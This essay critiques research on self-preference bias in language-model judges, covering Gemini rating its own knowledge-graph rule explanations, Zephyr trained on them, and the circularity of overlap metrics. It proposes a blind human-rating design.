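Model judges tend to favour their own writing. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li report that Gemini 2.0 Flash did not, but the correlations they published can't show this. If people gave three of Gemini's explanations 2, 3 and 4, and Gemini gave them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation would be 1 even though Gemini rated each one a point higher. A better test would compare the judge's average with the human average, separately for its own explanations and for another model's.

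Language models can favor their own text even when they judge it with yes-or-no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program could verify. When a text failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. At that rate, a judge that wrongly passed 20% of other models' failures would pass more than 30% of its own. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

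Galvan-Sosa and colleagues tried to keep GPT-4o from favouring its own explanations by asking it only about individual criteria, never whether an explanation was good or bad. Based on its answers, its own explanations were classed as bad about as rarely as other models' were. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out favouritism, because GPT-4o's explanations may have deserved to be classed as bad more often.

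### From ratings to references

The bias matters most when explanations that a judge approves become reference answers. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li wanted to train Zephyr, a small open model, to explain rules. Gemini both wrote the explanations and judged them. Explanations with high scores could go straight into the training data, while people reviewed and corrected those with low scores. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li split the 500 explained rules for each graph (Freebase and ogbl-biokg, a biomedical knowledge graph) into 400 for training, 50 for adjusting the method and 50 for the final test. The examples that people had directly checked went only into the last two groups.

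A correlation of 0.69 doesn't show how many bad explanations such a procedure lets through. Suppose 200 of 1,000 explanations contain an error, and the judge approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It will approve 780 explanations, and 60 of those (about 8%) will contain an error. The researchers report that their judge consistently identified imperfect explanations, but they don't say what share of good and bad explanations it approved. They compared it with people only on Freebase rules, not on biomedical ones.

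The researchers then measured how much Zephyr's explanations overlapped with the references. ROUGE is similar to BLEU but mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the new text, while METEOR also counts synonyms as matches.

| Measure | Freebase, before training | Freebase, after | Biomedical, before | Biomedical, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
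| METEOR | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

The rise in ROUGE from 0.02 to 0.78 is the most striking result, but the 0.02 is hard to believe. A BLEU of 0.38 normally means that at least 38% of the words in the new texts also occur in the references, and that the new texts aren't much shorter, so ROUGE should be far above 0.02. The researchers may have used an unusual version of ROUGE or made a mistake. The gains in BLEU and METEOR are therefore safer to rely on.

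Even these gains don't show that Zephyr's explanations became more correct. Zephyr learned from texts Gemini wrote, and its test score depended on how closely its explanations resembled other texts Gemini had drafted. People checked and corrected those drafts rather than writing their own references, so most of the wording was probably still Gemini's. Zephyr could therefore raise its score by learning phrases Gemini often uses. This would be especially easy for the biomedical rules, which draw on only 51 relations and five entity types.

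This circularity also hides mistakes. If Gemini often misread a certain relation and missed the error when judging, Zephyr would learn the misreading. The test would reveal it only if the test included that relation and the people who checked the drafts had caught the error.

Human ratings of new explanations would avoid this circularity. Three raters could each assess explanations of 50 rules not used in training. For each rule, they would see one explanation each from Zephyr before training, Zephyr after training and Gemini, in random order and without the models' names. They would score correctness against the rule and count missed and invented elements, so similarity to Gemini's wording would not affect the scores. This would take 450 ratings, half as many as phase 3 of the original study.
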